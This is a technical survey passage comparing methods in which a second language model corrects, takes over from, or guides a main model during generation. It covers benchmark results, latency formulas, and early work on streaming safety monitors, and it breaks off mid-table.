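Lou and colleagues paired a 2-billion-parameter corrector with Llama 2 70B for their main test of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the corrected answers with Llama 2 70B's own. The scores use the same measure as Aligner's, where zero means neither set of answers was better overall. The table also includes a variant in which the corrector writes the rest of the answer after the last round.

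| Rounds | Helpfulness, standard loop | Harmlessness, standard loop | Helpfulness, corrector finishes | Harmlessness, corrector finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2 | −29.2 | 40.5 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 76.1 | 9.7 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 73.4 | −23.1 | 54.3 | −5.6 |
| 7 | 41.2 | 36.0 | 29.7 | 24.1 |
| 8 | 27.9 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 22.2 | 7.5 | 28.0 |

The paper has two headline gains in helpfulness because its abstract and results section report helpfulness from different rounds. The abstract gives 41.2% for helpfulness and 36.0% for harmlessness, both from round 7. The results section gives 76.1% and 36.0%, the largest gain on each measure, from rounds 3 and 7. No single setting achieved both of these gains. At round 3, the gain in harmlessness was only 9.7%.

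Lou and colleagues say helpfulness falls in later rounds because the answers become too wordy. GPT-4, the judge, had instructions to watch for verbose and redundant responses, which may have made the fall steeper and favoured the short early answers. The training data could be one source of the wordiness, because the models that wrote the target sentences had instructions to improve neutral sentences as well as bad ones, and an improved sentence is often longer.

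Lou and colleagues say harmlessness keeps rising because corrected sentences are generally safe and more of them accumulate. The win rates support a rise only up to round 7, and they swing widely before then. The swings look like noise from a small sample. Nearly every harmlessness score equals a fraction with a small denominator (36.0% is 9/25, 9.7% is 3/31 and 24.1% is 7/29), which would be unlikely if each score came from all 700 test prompts. With about 25 comparisons, chance alone could easily move a score by 20 points.

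On the same main model, Aligner scored 21.3% for helpfulness and 7.2% for harmlessness. Stream Aligner's standard loop beat it on both measures only when run for 3, 7 or 8 rounds. A developer would need separate data to choose the number of rounds, since choosing it from the test results overstates the gain.

Accuracy on mathematics rose almost steadily with the number of rounds. The standard loop needed four rounds to overtake the main model in one pairing and six in the other, perhaps because a solution that stops early often has no final answer. A corrector with 8 billion parameters eventually raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy by 3.5 points. Lou and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B itself on the same questions. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its accuracy by 0.5 points and DPO raised it by 0.3, while Stream Aligner raised it by 5.8. However, the fine-tuned models needed no second model to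 produce an answer.

When the corrector finished the answer itself, the system beat the main model in mathematics after one round. Lou and colleagues suggest that a few key steps decide whether a solution succeeds, so one early repair can be enough. Harmlessness also peaked sooner and higher than in the standard loop, at 50.0% after three rounds, though the same small samples make that peak doubtful. Helpfulness peaked one round later and more than 20 points lower than in the standard loop. By round 10 the two versions were close on both measures, so Lou and colleagues kept the standard loop, which needs less computation, as their main method.

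### Whether the correction has to enter the running answer

Stream Aligner's results do not show how much of the gain comes from the main model continuing from repaired text. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, tested this more directly in *Features as Rewards* (2026).

Prasad and colleagues use probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to find factual claims that are probably false. When a probe flags a claim, the model, Gemma 3 12B, decides in a separate context whether to keep, withdraw or correct it. The software either inserts the correction into the running answer, and the model continues from there, or records the correction and leaves the answer unchanged. Prasad and colleagues tested both conditions on about 1,000 questions that call for long factual answers, before and after training the model by reinforcement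 learning to write better corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, counted the false claims.

| Model | False claims per answer, corrections recorded | False claims per answer, corrections inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.5 | 13.0 |
| After training | 15.8 | 9.6 |

Inserting the corrections made the model write fewer false claims. The model also wrote slightly fewer claims overall, about 59 per answer instead of 63, but that accounts for only a small part of the drop in false claims.

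Prasad and colleagues report a 58% total reduction in false claims, counting those that a correction resolved. They attribute 10 points to training, 13 to corrections that fixed the claims they addressed, and 35 to the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. When the system recorded its corrections without inserting them, the total reduction was still 31%, because more false claims remained for the corrections to resolve. Insertion therefore added roughly 25 points overall.

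The corrections had this effect even when most of them were poor. Before training, only about 21% of the model's corrections to false claims properly fixed or withdrew the claim, yet inserting the corrections still cut the number of false claims by a quarter. Much of the benefit probably came from the model generating more careful text once its context included corrections of its earlier output. Prasad and colleagues suspect something similar.

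Unlike Stream Aligner, the software in this experiment leaves the wrong claim in the answer and adds the correction after it, according to the appendix, although the main text describes corrections as replacing the original claims. The result shows that a correction in the prefix helps, but not that the error must be removed.

Insertion also introduced some errors. About once per answer, a probe flagged a true claim by mistake, and the trained model almost never reaffirmed the claim. In about 3% of answers, a bad correction ruined everything after it. When asked about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, for example, the model correctly fixed one detail but later wrote that it knew of no such case. It then kept describing the case and retracting each description.

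### Editing an error against pointing it out later

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies the removal of errors from a model's response. In ordinary feedback, a user sends a new message pointing out a mistake, and the model writes a new response with the old one still in its context. With in-place feedback, the user edits the mistake in the response itself and deletes the text that depends on it, and the model continues from there. GPT-5-mini played the user in most of the tests, first writing the feedback and then making the edits. On the mathematics and science questions, it could see the correct answer while writing the feedback but could not reveal it.

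A third condition separates two possible benefits. GPT-5-mini made the same edit, but the model received the edited response in a new message, and the whole earlier conversation stayed in the prefix. The table gives the share of problems solved by the tenth response.

| Test and main model | Ordinary feedback | Edited text in a new message | Continue from edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
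| Hard mathematics, Gemma 3 4B | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Graduate science, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Graduate science, Gemma 3 4B | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

Continuing directly from the edited text worked best in all four cases, scoring 1.6 to 8 points higher than sending the same edit in a new message. The smallest gain was two questions on the 126-question science test. In science, most of the improvement came from the edit itself, because the model no longer had to work out where and how to apply the feedback. In mathematics, most of it came from continuing in a clean context.

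In-place feedback still worked better when the feedback identified a mistake without saying how to fix it. With such feedback, Gemma scored 72.2% on the hard mathematics problems when it was given in place and 67.0% when it was given in the ordinary way. In logic puzzles, in-place edits also led models to fix more errors that the feedback had not mentioned, as one would expect if correcting one step improves the steps that follow.

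A better editor might achieve more than these tests show. A judge model rated only 40.6% of GPT-5-mini's edits to Gemma's mathematics as appropriate, and most of the others fixed only part of the problem or deleted too much. But the gains were smaller for stronger main models. With Llama 3.1 70B, in-place feedback scored 2.2 points higher than ordinary feedback on mathematics and 2.4 points higher on science after five responses.

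*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which studies long tasks made of simple steps, also supports keeping errors out of the prefix. In one test, Gemma 3 12B was given only its most recent turns, so its context held fewer of its own past errors. It did better as this window shrank, although the method suits only tasks that do not depend on older turns. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully stop past errors from leading to new ones.

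Models that reason at length may need this help less. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises tests on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Earlier errors caused further errors at every size, but the effect disappeared when the models used their thinking mode. The models were looking up numbers and adding them, so the result may not hold when the error is a mistaken assumption in a difficult proof.

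In one comparison, correcting each sentence as it was written gave no better quality than correcting the whole answer afterward. *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025) used a small trained verifier to find false statements and GPT-4o to rewrite them. On questions with several valid answers, both methods raised Mistral 7B's score from 26.4 to 32.3 and lowered GPT-4o's own score from 35.7 to about 32.

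A possible explanation is that the main model did not continue from the repaired sentences. In Ko and colleagues' equations, every draft sentence comes from the main model's answer to the original question. The repaired text goes to the verifier and the rewriting model, but no explicit step returns it to the main model. If the main model did not use the repairs, the sentence-level version lacked the feature that could have improved later sentences. It did rewrite about 40% fewer tokens on one dataset and 32% fewer on the other.

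### Letting the main model redo a failed step

The second system can leave the correction to the main model, as it does in *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, November 2026). The checker in that paper is an ordinary program that finds equations in the text as the model writes them, substitutes numbers for any variables, and tests whether the two sides agree.

The main model keeps writing during the check. If an equation fails, the software deletes everything after the failed step and adds a short notice in the model's own voice. The failed equation stays in the prefix so that the notice can refer to it. The notice states that the line is wrong, gives the two values that disagree, and begins a new attempt. The main model then redoes the step. The software allows at most three interruptions per question.

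Elimelech and colleagues tested three models on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, five times each. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3 30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma 4 12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3 4B. Answers became 6% to 7% longer in tokens. Each check took about 25 milliseconds of ordinary processor time, and an interruption typically discarded only a few tokens.

Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers where the checker had flagged a failed equation and hardly changed among the rest. For Qwen3 30B, most of the net gain came from problems that it solved on some attempts but not others. This fits the design, since the notice gives the model a chance to use what it already knows but does not teach it a new method.

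The checker tests each equation without using the question, so it cannot catch a misread problem, a poor strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise. It can also reject an equation that holds only under the problem's special conditions. It found a failed equation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model.

Even when the check found a failed equation, the main model reached the right answer in only 21% to 51% of those cases. A trained corrector that rewrote the step might do better, or might introduce errors of its own. Elimelech and colleagues did not compare flagging the failed equation with rewriting the step or deleting the equation.

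### Delay

Correcting by sentence lets the reader see the first words sooner but usually makes the complete answer take longer. Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences of $s$ tokens each. The main model writes $v_m$ tokens per second and the corrector $v_c$. Each handover between them takes $h$ seconds, and the reader sees the corrector's words as it writes them. If the corrector waits for the whole answer, the times to the first words and to the complete answer are

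$$F_{\text{whole}} = \frac{ns}{v_m} + h, \qquad T_{\text{whole}} = \frac{ns}{v_m} + \frac{ns}{v_c} + h.$$

If it corrects each sentence before the main model continues, they are

$$F_{\text{sentence}} = \frac{s}{v_m} + h, \qquad T_{\text{sentence}} = \frac{ns}{v_m} + \frac{ns}{v_c} + (2n-1)\,h.$$

The last term counts $n$ handovers to the corrector and $n-1$ back. Take ten sentences of 25 tokens, a main model that writes 50 tokens per second, a corrector that writes 100, and handovers of 0.1 seconds:

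| Method | First words appear | Answer is complete |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Almost at once | 5.0 seconds |
| Correct the whole answer | 5.1 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Correct each sentence | 0.6 seconds | 9.4 seconds |

The sentence-level version is better for someone reading along, since most people take more than 9.4 seconds to read 250 tokens, but it is worse for a program that needs the complete answer.

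When handovers take almost no time, the first words appear $n$ times sooner. Lou and colleagues found that the first words appeared ten times sooner with Stream Aligner than with Aligner, which matches the formula for ten sentences. Stream Aligner also took 20% less time per token, because the small corrector wrote more of the text. The formula doesn't include this saving because it assumes that both methods produce the same amount of text.

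Two changes would shorten the wait. The corrector could output a single "keep" token for a good sentence instead of copying it. In the example, if eight of the ten sentences needed no change, this would save nearly two seconds. The main model could also draft the next sentence while the corrector works, and discard that draft only if the previous sentence changes. Elimelech and colleagues' checker works this way, so a sentence that passes the check causes no pause.

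### Computation, access and text already shown

Both models have to stay in memory, and the corrector has to process the question and the growing answer. If it stores its intermediate results, it reads most of the text only once. If it instead rereads everything for each new sentence, it reads 1,375 tokens of answer text in the ten-sentence example rather than 250, and the total grows with the square of the number of sentences.

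The developer also needs a way to make the main model continue from edited text. Choi and colleagues note that most commercial providers do not offer this, which kept them from testing closed models. This restriction weakens one of the usual reasons for using a second model, which is to improve a main model whose owner keeps the weights private. An Aligner-style corrector avoids the problem because it runs after the main model has finished.

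Stream Aligner can hold back each sentence until the corrector has finished, so the reader never sees a rejected draft. But the corrector rewrites only the newest sentence. If the fifth sentence shows that the second was wrong, the reader may already have relied on the second, and the system must either change it on the screen or add a visible correction.

Only the second option works for speech. In *RelayS2S* (2026), a system for spoken conversation, a fast model begins the reply and a slower language model continues it. The slower model's prompt states that the user has already heard the opening. If the opening contains an error, the slower model must correct it aloud, with a phrase such as "wait, I mean", and then continue.

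## Letting another model write the next words, then handing back

In a takeover, the second model adds to the existing text instead of revising it as a corrector does. It writes the next token, the next step or everything that remains, so the software does not have to delete anything.

For a takeover of single tokens, let $x_t$ be the prefix at position $t$, $p_m$ the main model and $p_h$ the helper, meaning the model that takes over. The trigger sets $g_t$ to 1 when the helper should write and to 0 otherwise:

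$$y_t \sim \begin{cases} p_h(\cdot \mid x_t) & \text{if } g_t = 1,\\ p_m(\cdot \mid x_t) & \text{if } g_t = 0.\end{cases}$$

Each token comes from only one of the two models, and both continue from the same text. A sentence-level corrector receives the main model's draft, but the helper has no draft to revise, so it cannot repair an earlier mistake. It can only steer the text that follows or write a sentence retracting the mistake.

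### Triggering on uncertainty

The simplest trigger is a threshold $\gamma$ on the main model's highest next-token probability, which the model computes anyway:

$$g_t = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \max_w p_m(w \mid x_t) < \gamma.$$

Suppose the question is how many legs three spiders have, the threshold is 0.4, and each word is one token. The probabilities here are invented:

| Position | Main model's likeliest word | Its probability | Who writes | Word added |
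|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Six" | 0.21 | Helper | "Each" |
| 2 | "spider" | 0.88 | Main model | "spider" |
| 3 | "has" | 0.93 | Main model | "has" |
| 4 | "eight" | 0.38 | Helper | "8" |

The first takeover changes the whole answer, because the main model now continues from "Each" and works the number out instead of guessing it. The second takeover achieves nothing, because the main model had split its probability between "eight" and "8", which are both right. A low top probability can mean that the model lacks the answer, or only that several next words would be good.

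### Nudging a model that has not learned to follow instructions

Later work on this trigger builds on *Nudging*, in which Fei, Razeghi and Singh paired a large "untuned" model with a small chat model, without training either one further. The untuned model had learned to predict text but had not been trained to follow instructions.

The method relies on the observation that instruction training changes only a few of a model's word choices. In a comparison of Llama 2 70B with its chat version on mathematics questions, the two models ranked different tokens first more than 90% of the time when the untuned model's top probability was below 0.1. Only 11% of all positions had a top probability below 0.5, but they included over 80% of the positions where instruction training had made a clear difference.

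A small chat model can often replace the large one at these positions. In the Llama 2 family, the large chat model's first choice was among the small one's top three 65% to 83% of the time, depending on the task. In the OLMo family, the figure was only 38% to 47%.

The helper writes a whole word at each takeover instead of one token, because models from different families split words differently. It also drafts a few tokens ahead. If that draft reaches the end of the answer, the software adds it and stops. The table gives average scores on eleven tests of reasoning and knowledge, with thresholds of 0.3 or 0.4:

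| Model family | Large untuned model | Small chat model | Both together | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

The helper wrote about a tenth of the text, mostly opening words such as "Great" and list numbers such as "1.", while the untuned model supplied most of the facts and reasoning. With Llama 2, the pair ran at 87% of the speed of the large model alone.

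The untuned models scored low partly because they did not answer in the required way. Gemma 2 27B solved 6.7% of grade-school mathematics problems alone and 74.6% with the helper. On a task of giving the last letters of several words, the main model scored 6.7% alone, the helper 4.7%, and the two together 86%. A bigger helper barely changed the results, while a bigger main model improved them a great deal. The helper brought out abilities that the main model already had, such as arithmetic. A main model already trained to follow instructions would probably gain much less from the helper.

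### When guidance makes the answer worse

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tried the same method on nine newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Some pairs beat the main model alone, and others did worse. Pairs in which one Qwen model guided another failed on all six tests. Even the successful pairs fell well short of ordinary instruction training. On samples of 100 mathematics questions, the pairs scored between 27% and 67%, while the main models' own chat versions scored 86% or 87%.

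Pairs tended to do worse once the helper wrote more than about 20% of the tokens, and the correlation between the helper's share and worse results was statistically significant on three of the six tests. Gan and colleagues suggest that words that are hard for the main model are often hard for the helper too. A poor word from the helper would then leave the main model less certain about the next one, which would trigger more takeovers. The correlation does not prove this, because a main model that is bad at a task would be both uncertain and inaccurate even without help.

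Limiting the helper's share of the text did not solve the problem, because the limit blocked good words as well as bad ones. When the software blocked all further help after the helper had written 15% of the text, mathematics scores fell for all four pairs tested, in one case from 67% to 58%.

Gan and colleagues' own method, BlendIn, keeps the uncertainty trigger but averages the two models' probabilities instead of handing the word over. It gives more weight to the model that is more confident:

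$$p(w) = \alpha\, p_h(w) + (1-\alpha)\, p_m(w), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\hat p_h}{\hat p_m + \hat p_h} + 0.1\, p_m(w_h).$$

Here $\hat p_m$ and $\hat p_h$ are the two models' highest probabilities, and $w_h$ is the helper's first choice. The last term gives the helper slightly more weight if the main model also assigns that word a reasonably high probability. The software caps $\alpha$ at 1 and picks the word with the highest blended probability.

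Suppose the main model gives "add" a probability of 0.35 and "multiply" 0.02, while the helper gives "multiply" 0.25 and "add" 0.20. The trigger fires, and plain nudging would write "multiply". In BlendIn, the helper's weight $\alpha$ is about 0.42, so "add" gets 0.29 and "multiply" gets 0.12, and BlendIn writes "add". However, because the formula uses confidence as a sign of reliability, it also gives more weight to a helper that is confident and wrong.

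BlendIn needs no training, but its measured benefit is small. The paper's headline improvement of up to 50% is a rise from 10 to 15 successes on a sample of 100 safety prompts. Gan and colleagues also compared BlendIn with plain nudging nine times on full test sets, and no gain exceeded two percentage points or the margin of error. An appendix gives a mathematics score of 12% for what appears to be the same pair of models and settings that scored 29% in the main results. The takeover rate may prove more useful than the blending, since a developer can measure it on a small sample and drop an unsuitable pair early.

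*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks at the guide's uncertainty instead of the main model's. The guide is a trained network with only 4 million parameters, taken from an earlier system. It accepts or rejects each token the main model proposes, and after a rejection the software tries the main model's next candidate. The guide writes nothing itself, but the method raises the same question of when a weak model should interfere with a strong one.

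The guide's decisions were often close to a coin toss. Zhu and colleagues therefore added an untrained rule that lets the guide act only when it is fairly certain and the word carries content. The rule computes

$$R_t = \big(\ln 2 - H_t\big)\, S_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the guide's accept-or-reject decision, a measure of its uncertainty, and $S_t$ runs from 0 for very common words to 1 for rare ones. A 50–50 decision makes the first factor zero, and a 90–10 decision makes it 0.37. The guide acts if $R_t$ reaches a set multiple of its recent average. It is thus unlikely to interfere with "the" or "of", however certain it is.

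The rule skipped about half of the guide's interventions. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, judge models preferred the resulting answers to those from a guide that acts at every token, by a net average of 4.9% on the same scale as Aligner's results. The answers also did better than those from a guide that acted equally often but on randomly chosen tokens, so the choice of tokens mattered.

On safety tests, Zhu and colleagues report a gain of up to 15.6% over constant guidance, but that figure is roughly the average of a 36.2% gain in helpfulness and a 5.5% loss in harmlessness. Harmlessness was lower than under constant guidance in eight of nine comparisons using three versions of Mistral 7B, but higher in five of six using two Llama models. Guiding the main model less often can therefore weaken protection, depending on which model it is.

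### A switch that learns from both models

A threshold on the main model's confidence doesn't measure whether the helper would do better. Co-LLM, a takeover system older than *Nudging*, learns from examples when the helper would do better. It was introduced in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (Shen, Lang and colleagues, 2024). Co-LLM adds a small switch to the main model, which uses the model's last hidden state to compute $s_t$, the probability of letting the helper write the next token.

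No one labels the positions where the helper should step in. Training maximises the probability that the two models together assign to each correct token $y_t$:

$$P(y_t \mid x_t) = (1-s_t)\,p_m(y_t \mid x_t) + s_t\,p_h(y_t \mid x_t).$$

If the main model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and the helper gives it 0.7, raising $s_t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the combined probability from 0.40 to 0.64, so training raises $s_t$. If the main model gives the higher probability, training lowers $s_t$. After training, the helper writes whenever $s_t$ passes a threshold, which the researchers choose using a small set of separate questions.

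Training adjusts both the switch and the main model, Llama 7B, on each task's own data, but leaves the helper unchanged. The helper was Llemma 34B, a model specialised in the subject, for mathematics and Meditron 70B for medicine.

| Test | Main model, fine-tuned | Helper alone | Co-LLM | Llama 70B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 34.5 | 14.5 | 43.5 | 52.5 |
| Harder mathematics | 7.6 | 6.3 | 24.5 | 11.7 |
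| Medical questions, average | 33.0 | 33.7 | 35.6 | 35.5 |

On the harder mathematics problems, the pair scored about three times as high as either model alone. As with nudging, one model supplied the form of an answer and the other supplied knowledge, but here the small model supplied the form and wrote with the larger one's help. The gain in medicine was slight, and on short factual questions the pair scored 21.5, below the fine-tuned main model's 23.7.

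Shipps gives a simple example in *Enhancing LLM collaboration for smarter, more efficient solutions*, an MIT article on the project. When asked for $a^3 \cdot a^2$ with $a = 5$, the general model alone answered 125, while the general and expert models together reached the correct answer, 3,125. Shipps also reports that the researchers are considering a way to backtrack when the expert model is wrong.

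### Sending single steps to a stronger model

Several systems for reasoning call a stronger model only where the solution seems likely to go wrong. Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, use Qwen2.5 3B as the cheap main model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expensive helper. The process repeats for each step:

1. The main model drafts a step, which ends at a blank line.
2. A process reward model, trained to judge single steps of reasoning, estimates how likely the step is to be correct.
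3. A router accepts the draft or rejects it.
4. If the router rejects it, the software deletes the draft and the helper writes the step from the earlier steps.
5. The main model writes the next step.

TRIM is best understood as undoing one step and then letting the helper take over. It resembles correction because it deletes the rejected draft, but the helper writes a new step without using that draft.

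The simplest router rejects any step whose score falls below a threshold, and needs no training. Kapoor and colleagues also train a small network as a router, using reinforcement learning. Its inputs are the current score, the lowest earlier score, the length of the step and its place in the solution. Its reward is 1 for a right final answer, minus a penalty for every token the helper writes. This router can learn not to replace a bad step when the solution is already too flawed to reach the right answer.

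The third version treats the scores as unreliable evidence about which of three situations the solution is in: correct so far, wrong only in the latest step, or already wrong earlier. It estimates the probability of each and then plans when to get help. Kapoor and colleagues fit the estimates to solutions marked step by step and use an existing planning program to compute the policy.

The table shows how many tokens Claude had to write to close 95% of the accuracy gap between the two models, as a percentage of the tokens it writes when it answers every question alone.

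| Method | MATH-500 | AIME (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Best router that assigns whole questions | 54% | 81% |
| TRIM, score threshold | 25% | 43% |
| TRIM, trained router | 17% | 38% |
| TRIM, planner | 18% | 28% |

Choosing which model writes each step clearly reduces the number of tokens the larger helper model writes, though less on harder problems, where the main model needs help more often. The reduction in total computation is smaller, because these figures leave out the computation used by the main model and the process reward model. The process reward model has 7 billion parameters, more than the main model it checks. Both writing models are ordinary ones, as is the process reward model, which already existed.

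### Replacing a few decision tokens

A takeover can be much shorter than a step. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from Co-LLM's, let a reasoning model take over for one token at a time. The main model was an untuned Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, and the helper was Qwen3 8B in its thinking mode. Neither model had extra training.

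The trigger measures how much the two models disagree:

$$s_t = -\sum_w p_m(w \mid x_t)\,\log p_h(w \mid x_t).$$

The score is high when the main model assigns high probability to words that the helper assigns low probability. The helper takes over if the score passes a fixed threshold and stands out from the scores just before it. The researchers set the threshold beforehand using separate problems.

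Disagreement was rare overall and most common near the start of an answer. It was also disproportionately common on planning tokens, words that set the direction of the solution, such as those that begin a check. These made up 1.9% of the main model's text but 33.3% of takeovers. The other two-thirds of takeovers fell on tokens that carry out a plan, so the helper did more than plan. These percentages depend on a simple automatic rule for sorting tokens into the two groups.

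In one example, the main model had to add up the goals in a football match. On its own, it answered 10, then 42, then 13.5, and got stuck repeating itself. When the helper supplied words such as "Wait" and "check" at an ambiguous clause, the pair reached 16, with the main model still doing most of the writing.

Placing the takeovers well mattered more than having many of them, as average accuracy on six mathematics tests shows:

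| Who writes | Helper's share of tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 0% | 13.0% |
| Helper at random positions | 25% | 26.4% |
| Helper at the beginning only | 25% | 25.7% |
| Helper where the models disagree | About 4% | 29.1% |
| Helper where the models disagree | About 13% | 52.4% |
| Helper alone | 100% | 78.1% |

At 13%, the pair also beat the 43.4% scored by the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its own reasoning training. The comparison favours the pair because its helper is more than ten times as large.

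Shen and colleagues report that across 400 problems, takeovers turned 152 failures into successes and 3 successes into failures. The scores on the separate tests imply that these counts are for the 13% setting and treat a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. On that measure, the main model solved 188 problems alone, so takeovers repaired about 72% of its failures and reversed under 2% of its successes.

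These rates make the helper look better than it is, because a problem that the main model used to solve in six of eight attempts and now solves in only one does not count as damaged. With a 1.7-billion-parameter main model and a 6% share for the helper, accuracy per attempt on grade-school mathematics dropped from 75.4% to 72.0%, even though the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 93% to 97%.

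The method also saves no computation in this form, because measuring disagreement requires running the large model at every position. The researchers therefore present it as a way to study where reasoning goes wrong. A version that needs less computation uses only the main model's uncertainty, which peaks at many of the same positions, and it recovered most of the benefit when takeovers were rare.

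### Finding a word that the weaker model can use

The token the helper ranks highest is not always the best one for the main model to continue from. A large helper may skip a step that a small main model needs written out. *FutureBridge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a third component, a reranker, to choose among candidate tokens from both models. The chosen token is added to the answer, and the small model continues from there.

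To train the reranker, Li and colleagues have the large model finish a solution and keep it only if the final answer is right. They save the tokens $f_1,\dots,f_H$ that follow the current position, up to 128 of them. Then they put each candidate $c$ in that position and measure how likely the small model finds the same continuation:

$$B(c) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p_m(f_h \mid x_t, c, f_1,\dots,f_{h-1}).$$

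A high score means the candidate makes the rest of a correct solution easier for the small model to follow. The reranker learns to predict these scores from the prefix and the candidate alone, since no finished solution exists when the system is in use. The reranker is a LoRA adapter on a copy of the small model, and both writing models stay unchanged.

The scores may still favour the large model's own choice, because the saved continuation was written to follow that token and may fit poorly after a different one. On five mathematics tests, FutureBridge raised the average score of Qwen3 1.7B by 35.1% in relative terms. The baseline was the small model alone, so the gain includes any benefit from the large model's help as well as from the reranker.

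### A tiny model that starts the answer

A weak model can also start the response and a strong one finish it. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* describes a system that does this to speed up responses on watches and smart glasses. A model on the device writes the first four to eight words, which appear on the screen immediately, while a large model on a remote server prepares the rest.

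The researchers trained the opening models from scratch on chat conversations. These models have 8 to 30 million parameters, far fewer than most small language models. On a small test computer, the 28-million-parameter version produced four words in 55 milliseconds, while a remote model can take from 0.2 to more than 5 seconds to produce its first word. The large model is an ordinary one, prompted to finish the sentence on the screen because a chat model would otherwise tend to reply to the opening or start again.

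The prompt also includes instructions for repairing a bad opening. The researchers compared three styles of repair: the large model could write "Correction:" and state the problem, move on with a natural bridging sentence, or joke about the mistake. Fifteen people ranked the results, with the natural bridge first and the open correction last. A smooth repair may be pleasant to read, but it makes the original error easier to miss. The researchers recommend the open correction where accuracy matters most.

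The large model corrected longer openings more often: 3.7% of four-word openings, 8.4% of eight-word openings and 16.4% of sixteen-word openings. These figures count only the faults the large model detected, so the true error rates could be higher.

The same fifteen people compared joint answers, each made of an eight-word opening and a continuation, with answers written entirely by the large model. They preferred the joint answer 28% of the time and the large model's 23% of the time, and saw no difference in the other 49%. The handover therefore seems to do little harm to perceived quality. The study did not separately measure whether the joint answers were as accurate, and the automatic judge of the combined text scored only fluency, coherence, repetition and tone.

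### Changing the word scores without a handover

Kishore's correction module, which adjusts a model's scores for every candidate word, is a borderline case. A language model turns a list of scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, into probabilities. If $\ell$ is that list and $h$ is the main model's last hidden state, the module changes the scores to

$$\ell' = \ell + g\, W_{\text{up}}\, \phi(W_{\text{down}}\, h).$$

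The two matrices form a bottleneck, as in LoRA. $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $g$ is a single learned number that sets the strength of the adjustment. Unlike the gate in a takeover, $g$ is the same at every position. Both parts contribute to every token, so there is no handoff between models.

Training changes only the module's 34 million parameters and leaves the main model, Gemma 4 E2B, unchanged. The module trains first on correct answers, then on pairs of right and wrong answers. The first stage also penalizes large changes to the main model's probabilities. Kishore found no change in scores on the general tests, possibly because this penalty leaves the module with little effect on text unlike its training examples.

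The module scored 53.3% on the exam, a figure the paper mistakenly describes as the share of the main model's errors that the module corrected. The net gain was 47% of the main model's 53 errors. When Kishore reworded the exam questions slightly, the score fell to 43.3%. The prototype is also slow, taking about one second per token on a desktop chip, because it reprocesses the whole text for every token.

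*Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) combines score adjustment with takeover. At each token, a trained router selects one of several specialist models and adds its own scores to the specialist's. It adds scores because even a strong specialist fails on some tokens, and choosing between specialists doesn't help when all of them are wrong. Adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling them, so a word that either model gives a very low probability is rarely chosen. With BlendIn's averaging, such a word can still be chosen if the other model gives it a high probability.

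## Interrupting and redirecting unsafe text

An uncertainty trigger can miss dangerous advice that the main model generates with confidence, so systems meant to prevent harm check the content of the text instead. They usually use a guard model, or a probe like those Prasad and colleagues used to find false claims.

Once the trigger fires, the system can stop the answer, roll back and retry, replace the whole answer, or continue from the same point in a safe direction. Suppose the trigger fires just after the main model has told someone to mix bleach with vinegar:

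| Response | What the reader gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | An answer that breaks off | The reader may already have seen the dangerous advice, and gets no further help |
| Roll back and retry | A new sentence in place of the vinegar advice | The new sentence may be just as bad |
| Replace the answer | A refusal or a completely new answer | The sound advice about mould disappears too |
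| Continue safely | The vinegar advice, followed by a warning about chlorine gas | The dangerous words stay on the screen |

### Why half-written answers are harder to judge

Developers train most guard models on complete answers. They can run one on a partial answer every few tokens, but the model then classifies the text as if it were complete. For example, an answer that has just explained how a poison works might continue with first aid advice or with instructions for making the poison.

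Frequent checks also give a guard model more chances to be wrong. If each check wrongly flags a harmless text with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If each check has a 0.1% error rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one error in 300 checks is about 26%. Real checks overlap heavily, so the true figure would be lower, but it still grows with the length of the answer.

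Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured the problem. They trained judges of three sizes on complete answers and then ran them on growing ones. They also trained a "streaming content monitor" for unfinished text. The table gives F1 scores averaged over harmless and harmful answers:

| Size of judge (parameters) | Trained and tested on complete answers | Same judge on growing answers | Streaming monitor on growing answers |
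|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
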